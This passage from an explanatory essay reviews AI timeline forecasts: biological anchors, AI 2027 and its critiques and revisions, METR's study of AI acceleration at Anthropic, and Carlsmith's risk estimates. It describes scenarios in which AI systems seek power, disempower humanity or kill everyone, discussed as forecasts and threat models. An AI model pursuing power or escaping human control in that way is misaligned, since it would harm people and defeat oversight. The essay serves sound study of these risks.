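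A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy replied that a median about 30 years away fairly described the organisation's view in 2020. But the researcher thought it had made little difference to technical grants, because people nearly always want to act on the earlier dates, when their work can have more influence. An Open Philanthropy staff member had once refused to tell grantees what the organisation believed, in case they adjusted their beliefs to match. Another commenter had the impression that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at arrival in less than 30 years. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, a third recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected advanced AI sooner than forecast in Cotra's report.

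If the replies are right, the median had little effect on which technical projects were funded, and the 10% chance by 2031 may have mattered more. But several of these people had worked with the organisation or received its money, and Yudkowsky had long criticised it. Grant records from 2020 and 2021 would be much better evidence than people's memories.

### Cotra's revision and Davidson's model

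In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast from 2050 to 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes her explanation that the changes came mostly from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than from events.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate model in January 2023. It tracks effective compute, the computation used to train an AI model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains with four times as much computation as last year, and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, its effective compute has grown 12-fold.

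Cotra's model had AI arriving all at once, when somebody could afford the final training run. Davidson allowed for AI systems that do part of the economy's work before they can do all of it. He estimated that a system able to do every task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. In his model, investors increase their spending once AI reaches the 20% level, and the AI systems help design better chips and algorithms. Both effects speed up later progress, and they moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

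### Effective compute grew much faster than expected

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* is Alexander's post-mortem of the forecast. To meet Cotra's definition, AI would have to raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out. Nobody has built such AI yet, so her date could still turn out to be right, but five years of data are enough to check most of her inputs.

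Alexander relied on an analysis by John Crox, who used measurements from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Getting spending nearly right was an achievement, since a group of experienced forecasters had predicted in 2022 that the largest training run of 2024 would cost only $35 million. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%.

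If growth is constant, the time to reach a given requirement is

years = log(requirement / current level) / log(annual growth factor).

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10³⁵ was twelve orders of magnitude away. The assumed figures imply that the amount of computation would grow about 2.8-fold a year before allowing for algorithms. Correcting one figure at a time shows where the error was:

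| Growth assumed | Effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures (2.8 × 1.3) | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Amount of computation corrected (3.6 × 1.3) | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected (2.8 × 3.0) | 8.4-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected (3.6 × 3.0) | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Growth from 2020 would reach the requirement in 2042 at the original rate and in 2032 at the corrected one. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she assumed growth would slow once spending reached its ceiling. The corrected rate may not last either, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending for long once a single data centre costs hundreds of billions of dollars, which Crox expected to happen around 2030.

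Crox's own account, *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), differs from Alexander's in some important details. Crox put the growth assumed in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold a year and the measured growth at about 12-fold. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but Crox found that those numbers alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034.

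The rest of the shift to about 2030 came from a second change. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cut the estimated requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. His version replaced one poorly supported input with a measurement but added a rough estimate that mattered about as much.

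### Why the sensitivity analysis missed it

Cotra had acknowledged that, of the model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. By 2019, the most efficient program needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 program, than was needed in 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, but the study based this trend on only six programs.

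She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, because researchers had been able to work directly on image recognition, a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet test improvements on a transformative AI. Her reasoning was sensible, but she should have made the rate faster instead. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, and far more remained to be found at the frontier.

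The simplified calculation from earlier shows how much this input mattered. With the requirement at 10³⁵ FLOP and everything else unchanged, these are the dates for different rates of algorithmic progress:

| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | Year the training becomes affordable |
| --- | --- |
| 3 years | 2049 |
| 2 years | 2044 |
| 16 months | 2040 |
| 7.6 months (threefold progress a year) | 2033 |

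The choice of anchor also affected the forecast. At the slowest of these rates, a requirement a thousand times lower gives 2038 and one a thousand times higher gives 2061. Cotra gave the requirement a very wide range but fixed the rate of algorithmic progress in each version of the model, so the final probabilities reflected her uncertainty about the requirement but not about algorithmic progress. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that could change over time.

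Cotra published a spreadsheet and a program that let readers change the inputs, and Alexander tried the spreadsheet in 2022. He chose a faster rate of algorithmic progress, close to the one Hernandez and Brown had measured. He also slowed the fall in computing prices, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth and changed the weights on the anchors. Together these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift doesn't show that the model is robust, because faster algorithms bring the date forward while lower spending and slower price falls push it back, and changing them together hid the effect of each.

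The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the problem informally, arguing that the whole model depended on computing prices continuing to fall and adding, almost in passing, that Cotra's figure for algorithms deserved little trust. Alexander now thinks nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak inputs, but wrong about which input would fail.

In 2020, the obvious choice for a research funder would have been to pay for a better measurement of algorithmic progress. The existing data covered a few narrow tasks, and a study of language models could have moved the forecast date by a decade or more. Such measurements now exist, but they haven't settled the question. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the computation requirement halves every six to eight months, while *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60×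 per year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. One reader objected that the second result depended on a few models whose developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms.

### Whether the anchors measured anything relevant

Yudkowsky rejected the method in 2021, before anyone knew about the error in algorithmic progress. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, gives no information about when people will build AI, because they will build it in a different way. Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian who tries to predict when space travel will begin. The Victorian notes that the Moon travels through space, measures it, and uses the growth rate of ships to predict that space travel will begin in the year when ships are as big as the Moon.

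Yudkowsky later summarised his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". When pressed on whether her dates were too early or too late, he said they were too late, because either the existing methods would work soon or people would invent better ones before the 2050s. This argument has held up well so far, although it doesn't give a date that a funder could use.

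Defenders of the anchors point out that AI has improved largely because of more computation, as Cotra assumed. They also cite comparisons between natural and artificial versions of the same thing, where the performance gap often seems roughly similar from one comparison to the next. The former grantee who defended Open Philanthropy's record called the support for this pattern small and fragile, but still considered the method better than the alternatives.

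Alexander doesn't think any new method since 2020 has been big enough to count as the break with the past that Yudkowsky expected. He accepts that AI systems improved faster after 2024, when developers began letting them do more computation while answering a question. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 that this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, because the biological anchors model counted only the computation used in training.

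The main disagreement is about what the correction proves. Alexander was impressed that fixing one or two inputs produces a forecast that would have looked remarkably good six years later. The LessWrong critic compared the model to an economic forecast whose absurdly high and absurdly low scenarios happen to cancel out. A sensible middle value would not reassure anyone about a forecaster who included such scenarios. The critic thought the nematodes should have been a similar warning.

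The critic also concluded that the report probably made policy worse, but didn't identify a decision it had changed. If Open Philanthropy's technical grants already favoured early dates, the report would have done little harm there. It could still have done harm by making people outside the organisation feel they had decades to prepare.

Alexander's argument is the better one for a funder choosing what to study, because the model split the question into parts and one of them turned out to be measurable. It is less convincing as a defence of the forecast date, because anyone can identify the input that needed correcting once the data arrive. In 2020, the anchors looked at least as doubtful as the rate of algorithmic progress.

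### Whether the answer came first

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation for the error, which was that social pressure may have largely determined Cotra's conclusion in advance, without any intent to deceive. If she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. The commenter found it suspicious that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although Cotra attributed it mostly to thinking and conversation.

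Some of the agreement in 2020 looks odd in hindsight. The anchors spanned 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of Cotra's six models gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The median forecast on the site Metaculus was 2052, the same as Cotra's, and an earlier survey of 352 AI experts had a median of 2062. The different methods may have converged on the truth, or people may have preferred dates a few decades away.

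Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust the rate of algorithmic progress, because only one study of it existed. That isn't quite right, as she also mentioned a 2013 study of six other fields, which she chose not to examine in detail. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date from the start.

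Davidson's model is some evidence that social pressure did not influence forecasts, at least within Open Philanthropy. It appeared two months after ChatGPT had made early dates more respectable, but someone who helped build it says the basic argument was already in a spreadsheet in December 2021. The commenter admits the suspicion of social pressure is very hard to test. Funders could reduce the risk of such pressure by having different people estimate each input and not showing them the resulting date until all have finished.

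### Treating doubt as a reason for calm

Many people dismissed Cotra's forecast without checking which of its inputs was weak. They said nobody could know when advanced AI would arrive, yet kept assuming it was too far away to worry about. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. An uncertain forecast can be too early or too late, and Cotra's now looks too late.

Greater uncertainty about the forecast should have made an early arrival seem more likely. Suppose a reader in 2020 accepted the median of 2052 but thought the model was overconfident, and so made the distribution twice as wide. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years, the chance of transformative AI by 2031 rises from 10% to about 26%, and the chance that it doesn't arrive this century rises from just over 20% to about 34%.

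A reader who rejects the model and returns to an earlier belief still needs support for that belief. "Not for a very long time" is also a forecast, and most people who held it in 2020 had done much less work on it than Cotra had on hers. For a safety programme that needs ten years to produce results, the probability that advanced AI arrives by 2031 matters far more than the median forecast date, and doubts about the model were a reason to raise that probability.

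## AI 2027 and its revised timelines

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon surpass people at almost everything. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, led the project, and Scott Alexander wrote up the story. Cotra had estimated when companies could afford enough computation for advanced AI. Kokotajlo's group started from the tasks that AI systems could already do and estimated how long those systems would take to master the programming that AI research requires.

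The AI 2027 website has a story and appendices of numerical forecasts, which readers can easily confuse. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would adopt the goals they have in the story, because any single guess about such a detail is unlikely to be right. The year in the title was earlier than every forecaster's median estimate.

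### From 15 minutes to ten working years

One of the group's two timeline models extrapolates time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the measure in March 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the measure was needed because AI systems soon get nearly everything right on a test, and their scores on the next, harder test aren't comparable with the old ones. METR combined three sets of tasks and put them on one scale by timing people. The shortest tasks are a set of 66 that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

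METR found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, though it had few data points for the faster rate. AI 2027 started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months.

They then had to guess what horizon an AI would need to be a "superhuman coder", roughly one that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 working months. Lifland chose ten working years, to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. If a working year has 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's threshold is 1,000 times the starting horizon, or about 10 doublings, and Lifland's is 80,000 times, or about 16.3 doublings.

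Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance to constant doubling and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so n doublings take

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. The forecasters fixed the reduction at 10%, but other values give quite different dates:

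| Reduction in each doubling time | Months to 1.5 working months | Months to 10 working years | Months to infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (constant doubling) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

If the doubling time stays constant, an AI reaches Lifland's threshold 28 months after Jurkovic's. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap is less than 8 months. With that reduction, their 80-fold disagreement about what the AI must be able to do barely affects the forecast date, which depends heavily on the 10% figure.

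The full model drew most of its inputs at random from ranges and added a few months for the superhuman coder to become cheap. It then moved the dates earlier, because AI systems would speed up research before they could do all of it. The forecasters preferred their second model, which estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests and added time for the gaps between those tests and real work.

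### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism was titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025). titotal, a computational physicist, had expected to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but kept seeing it spread, with almost a million people visiting the website within a few weeks. The model's code was only about 300 lines long, so one person could check it in their spare time.

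Most of titotal's objections to the time-horizon model concern the superexponential curve. The curve reaches infinity before 2030, so entering that year into its equation gives a complex number. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the program still gave 2035 as its median date for a superhuman coder. That change adds about 36 doublings. With the point estimates, these would take more than 13 years at a constant rate, but on the 10% curve, where each doubling is faster than the last, they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months.

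titotal accepted that a curve with an infinity in it can be a reasonable approximation over a short period. Defenders of the curve argue that an AI able to do any job a person can do would have no maximum task length, so the horizon has to reach infinity at some point. That may be true, but it doesn't support a reduction of 10% over one of 5%, and the table shows that this choice moves Lifland's date by 14 months.

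One of the forecasters' other reasons for the curve was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. OpenAI was rumoured to have held GPT-4 for 7 months, whereas xAI released Grok 3 about a month after training it. titotal pointed out that this implies slower progress than the release dates suggest, because the two models came out 23 months apart but, if those delays are right, finished training 29 months apart.

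Another reason was that long tasks may not need many more skills than fairly long ones. The 10% reduction implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 60% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks. The faster doubling in 2024 and 2025 could have been a one-time gain from new training methods.

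Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He agreed to remove the argument about release delays and to correct parts of the write-up that did not match the code. A version of the model he released on 8 June had already replaced the fixed 10% with a range. He still disagreed with titotal about method, and the group kept the superexponential curve. titotal thought the new version dealt with some of the objections but not most.

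### Acting on a weak model

titotal was most worried that people were making life decisions based on a model this weak, and thought they should prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that such plans may not exist for advanced AI, and that doing nothing is also a bet.

A student who wants to work on AI safety could start now or take a five-year doctorate first. In the forecasters' version of the model, the superhuman coder arrives after 29, 37, 45 or 73 months, depending on the threshold and the curve. Three of those dates fall before the student would graduate. Taking the doctorate makes sense only if the later dates are likely enough, or if the degree would still be useful after an early arrival.

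The forecasters are right that the student can't avoid betting. But titotal's criticism affects the size of the bet, because a student inclined towards the doctorate should change plans only if the model adds something to what they already believed. A curve whose dates depend on an unexplained 10% should add little. The measured trend is better evidence, and even at a constant rate it reaches one of the two thresholds in under four years. Unlike the Colorado River's planners, the student has no tested model to use in looking for robust plans.

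### The move to later dates, and back

The group published a new model at the end of December 2025. In its three stages, AI systems automate coding, then acquire research taste (the ability to judge which experiments are worth running), and finally improve themselves much faster than people could improve them. The model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. The forecasters define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

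The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, and the group attributed most of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's headline dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, but attributes the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays a Guardian report and quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

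The next three revisions all went the other way:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model, early 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four reasons for the April change. METR had revised its task suite, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. The forecasters had also shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Finally, Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one.

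By a simple calculation, about three-quarters of the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast came from the faster doubling of time horizons, for which METR had data. Suppose the best AI had an 80% horizon of one hour and horizons doubled at a constant rate. Reaching three working years would take 69 months if they doubled every 5.5 months, and 50 months if they doubled every 4. *METR Time Horizons* describes the same speed-up as going from 3.3-fold growth a year to about tenfold. The rest of the shift came from Kokotajlo's judgement that the requirement could be lowered to one working year, which cuts the 50 months to 44. Opus 4.6 influenced the forecast twice, as a data point on the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement.

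METR's trend also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's suite. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, as much as Kokotajlo's entire April revision. The Redwood researcher had expected a factor of only about 4.

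### Coding uplift and revenue

By August the forecasters shared some of titotal's doubts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear how long a horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed so strongly about the shape of the curve that their predictions could differ vastly. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies.

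They preferred uplift. In the simplest version, the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a constant rate, so

months = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling time applies to the excess of uplift over 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

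The present uplift was hard to pin down. In an experiment with open-source developers that METR (2026) reported in February, AI reduced the time that tasks took by about 18% for developers who had been in an earlier study and 4% for new recruits, and neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part and do some of their tasks without it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had surveyed its own staff in April, and their average answer was fourfold. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, the evidence gives these dates:

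| Present uplift | Source | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | METR, new recruits | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR, earlier participants | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

The uplift's excess over 1 differs 75-fold between the top and bottom rows, yet the dates are less than three years apart. The doubling time affects the date more. With an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives November 2027, and 10 months gives early 2030. Anthropic's surveys implied roughly 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo argued that even if employees exaggerate, the surveys give the right growth rate unless employees exaggerate more each time. His own estimate was 5 months, longer than the surveys implied, because he partly deferred to two researchers who thought growth was slower.

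Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only weak support for those dates, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method and could see the resulting dates. Their final forecasts were also very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving after October 2070.

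The group also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found in its April update that they were moving about 65% as fast. By August they were moving 70% to 90% as fast. These figures depend heavily on what is counted. On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the measured uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A defender of the scenario replied that the leading companies' revenue, at first 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

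### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge the pace of research inside AI companies mostly from published models and the companies' own statements. Earlier that year, Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and found it too early to tell whether progress was speeding up. On 5 November, METR published a study of the question using Anthropic's internal data.

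Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

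METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

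Employees who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Overall progress had only doubled, so either they were exaggerating or most of the extra work did little to improve the models. Both are plausible, since researchers who write code 12 times as fast still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the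 acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. METR's overall estimate was a factor of 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in a note at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still state those conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go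 faster".

The redactions do the most harm to forecasts. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as limits on computing power. METR reported no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but anyone extrapolating the trend into 2027 needs to know how thoroughly METR looked for one. The acceleration is also clear only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those.

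METR's conclusions still deserve more weight than a company's own announcement, because METR had less reason to flatter Anthropic and sometimes disagreed with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration.

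### The November forecast

Five days after METR's study came out, the forecasters revised their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. This milestone is harder to reach than automating coding, so the revision was larger than the table of medians suggests. Kokotajlo's median for it had been about the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

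They took METR's study to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This roughly follows from the 1.9, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7 estimate put events about five months ahead of the AI 2027 story.

The group then estimated the date in several ways:

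| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
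| Extending employees' estimates of their own uplift | mid-2028 |

The first method keeps fewer than one run in 25, even with Kokotajlo's settings, and treats the 1.7 as known. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than in a typical run that matches only the 1.7. Most of the other methods assume that a recent trend will continue. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but did not expect any errors to change the main conclusion.

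### Evidence or overreaction

Each revision followed new evidence that supported a change in that direction, but the size of the November change is harder to justify. METR's estimate for all developers was 1.4, and if AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.4, the AI-driven speed-up is only 1.3. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers Kokotajlo had deferred to, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. On this reading, the study gave the forecasters much less reason to change their timelines.

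When a noisy study reports a result that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the model or the study may be wrong. Suppose a study like METR's would report a speed-up of about 1.7 with 60% probability if the true value is that high, and with 10% probability if it is lower. Someone who initially gave a 4% chance to a true value that high should then raise it to 20%, and someone who started at 20% should raise it to 60%. These error rates are invented, but they show that the forecasters could reasonably expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 only if they had other evidence or if the 4% had been too low.

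The second explanation is close to thezvi's complaint about the wider reaction in *Quickly, There's No Time*, which is that people who needed METR to confirm the acceleration should have updated earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing it for months. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before. thezvi agrees with the direction of the new forecasts, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat it as the default.

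The sequence of revisions is weak evidence of the same problem. Forecasters who have used everything they know shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates may mean that they adjusted too little each time. But if each direction were equally likely, three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, and the revision before these was towards later dates.

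The 2026 revisions seem to have responded to the evidence, slowly at first and then perhaps too strongly. The forecasters will soon be able to check their date, since 2027 is close. But their forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the same post calls for an industry-wide pause, which would make it impossible to tell whether the date was right.

### What the forecast changed

AI 2027 reached people with influence. Its authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and Antena 3 reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview. But these accounts contain no example of a law, grant or research programme that would have been different without the forecast. The clearest policy work to come out of the project is the group's own, including a proposal for regulating AI companies in the United States and a second scenario, AI 2040, about an international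 agreement.

McCandlish says Anthropic began arranging METR's study earlier in 2026 because it expected its own progress to keep accelerating, which suggests that the forecast did not inspire the study. METR's influence on the forecast is easier to document, since METR's time horizons, February experiment and November study each changed the forecast.

The forecast changed the forecasters' own research. Publishing the code let titotal find the fixed 10%, and the group's later work showed that the required time horizon was too uncertain to base a date on. In response, they looked for quantities that people could measure more directly, and by August they preferred coding uplift. A funder could have used the same weakness to choose a project. A larger experiment on uplift, designed so that the keenest users of AI didn't drop out, would have helped to show whether the first or last row of the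 uplift table was more accurate. The dates in those rows differ by about two and a half years.

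## Probabilities of AI catastrophe in funding and policy

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive doesn't measure how likely it is to end in disaster. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, the Open Philanthropy researcher who had estimated the brain's computing power, tried to put a number on the chance that by 2070 people will permanently lose control of the world to AI systems that seek power for themselves.

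### Six premises

Carlsmith divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe is the product of these six probabilities.

Other people later estimated probabilities for the same six premises. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave his figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Open Philanthropy paid the company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their medians from May 2023.

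| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can build and afford AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
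| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Small changes in the probabilities of the premises have a large effect on their product. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises the product from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic figures, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

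Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", but thought they would help people disagree more productively than a phrase like "significant risk". The table supports this view. The superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as he was on the first three premises combined, but about 50 times more optimistic on the last three, so they disagree about how much damage badly designed AI would do, not about whether anyone will build it. Part of the gap isn't about forecasting, because whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe is, as Carlsmith points out, largely an ethical question. If the superforecasters' estimate for the last premise were replaced with his 95%, their product would be 0.5%.

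In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Reaching 10% by changing only the fifth premise would require raising it from 40% to 78%.

### Whether six steps are too many

Soares thought the format itself had pushed the answer down. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to put each premise somewhere near 50%, and a chain of n such premises gives

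0.5ⁿ.

If each premise is assigned a 50% probability, multiplying the probabilities gives 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between them, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. Letting the format determine the estimate is known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

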